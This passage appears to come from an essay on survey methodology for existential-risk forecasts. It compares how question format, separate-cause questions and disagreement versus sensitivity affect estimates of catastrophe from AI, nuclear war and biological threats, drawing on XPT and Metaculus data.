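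Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they worry about looking silly if they bring it up. Either would make AI more sensitive to this kind of change than nuclear war, which people readily think of on their own. But a list affects which risks come to mind, and a percentage question about AI already names AI, so the result gives little reason to expect AI estimates to shift more than nuclear ones when researchers change the number scale. The result also depends on how researchers sort open answers. Elsey and Moss counted general references to war separately from nuclear weapons, and combining the two raised the share to 75%.

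Asking about each cause separately can also inflate the estimates. In July 2023, the Metaculus medians for the cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurred, were 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, even without natural pandemics or asteroids. Different people answered each question, and one disaster might have two causes, but a question that made everyone divide 100% between the causes would probably lower some of these figures. The medians don't show whether AI's would fall the most.

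### Nuclear and biological forecasts

A study of a single danger can't show whether AI estimates move more than nuclear or pandemic estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that tries to reduce nuclear risk, on forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as one or more nuclear strikes that kill over 10 million people. That is roughly an eightieth of the death toll that the XPT required. The experts gave 5% and a group of superforecasters gave 1%. Any gap between these numbers and the XPT estimates for AI could come from differences in cause, severity or date.

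That lower threshold would still be useful for comparing several causes of catastrophe. Pandemics have killed more than 10 million people several times, nuclear weapons have killed far fewer, and AI has no comparable history. If past cases keep estimates steady, a change of format should move pandemic estimates the least and AI estimates the most. If the shifts come from the number scale, estimates that start at the same percentage should move by similar amounts.

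It is as important to test whether question format changes biological estimates as it is for AI estimates, because researchers already use the biological ones in their work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the benefits of scientific research with the risk that it leads to a biological catastrophe. It treats the XPT forecasts as the gold standard for that risk, but stresses that they may be wrong and that superforecasters and specialists disagree substantially. If a new question format lowered both groups' forecasts, research would look safer without any new evidence about pathogens.

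### Disagreement is a different thing from sensitivity

XPT forecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, which can look like a sign that the AI estimates are less stable. Grilo measured the disagreement using yearly risks up to 2100. He removed answers of exactly zero, then divided the 95th percentile by the 5th.

| Cause of extinction | Answers of zero | Ratio of 95th to 5th percentile | Orders of magnitude |
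|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5 of 157 | 67,600 | 4.8 |
| AI | 7 of 163 | 489,000 | 5.7 |
| Nuclear war | 10 of 161 | 5,760 | 3.8 |
| Natural causes except pathogens | 9 of 159 | 66,500 | 4.8 |

These ratios show how much people differ from each other in one format, not how far their answers move between formats. Either can be large while the other is zero. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1 in a million, and each repeats their own estimate in the 1-in-X format, they disagree by five orders of magnitude but their sensitivity is zero. If everyone in a group says 5% in the first format and 1 in 15 million in the second, they don't disagree, but their sensitivity is 5.9 orders of magnitude.

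Wide disagreement may even come from firm opinions. The 22 people in the institute's later project each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the arguments about AI. The estimates of the concerned group and the sceptics began 250-fold apart and converged very little, though Karger thinks the two groups largely understood each other by the end. Changing the answer format may do little to shift the estimates of people like these.

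A lack of past cases doesn't explain the pattern in the table very well either. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions have left a geological record, yet forecasters disagreed about them more than about nuclear war. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI depends on how researchers measure it. The specialists' median was 2.6 percentage points above the superforecasters' for AI and about 0.5 points above for nuclear war. Measured as ratios, the gaps were almost the same, at 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear war.

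Disagreement and sensitivity could still have a common cause. If people make up a number on the spot, their answers will vary widely and will also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers could check this by asking the same people again in the same format a few weeks later. If each person's estimates change more for AI than for nuclear risk, part of the spread in AI estimates is noise, and a larger format effect for AI would be less surprising. If each person gives roughly the same answer as before, the spread reflects real differences of opinion.

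Ten forecasters gave zero for nuclear war and seven gave zero for AI, so answers of zero are not unique to AI. Superforecasters gave eight of the ten zeros for nuclear war and six of the seven for AI. Grilo supposes that they meant an astronomically low chance, not an impossible event. If they had to give a tiny number instead, the median would hardly move for either risk.
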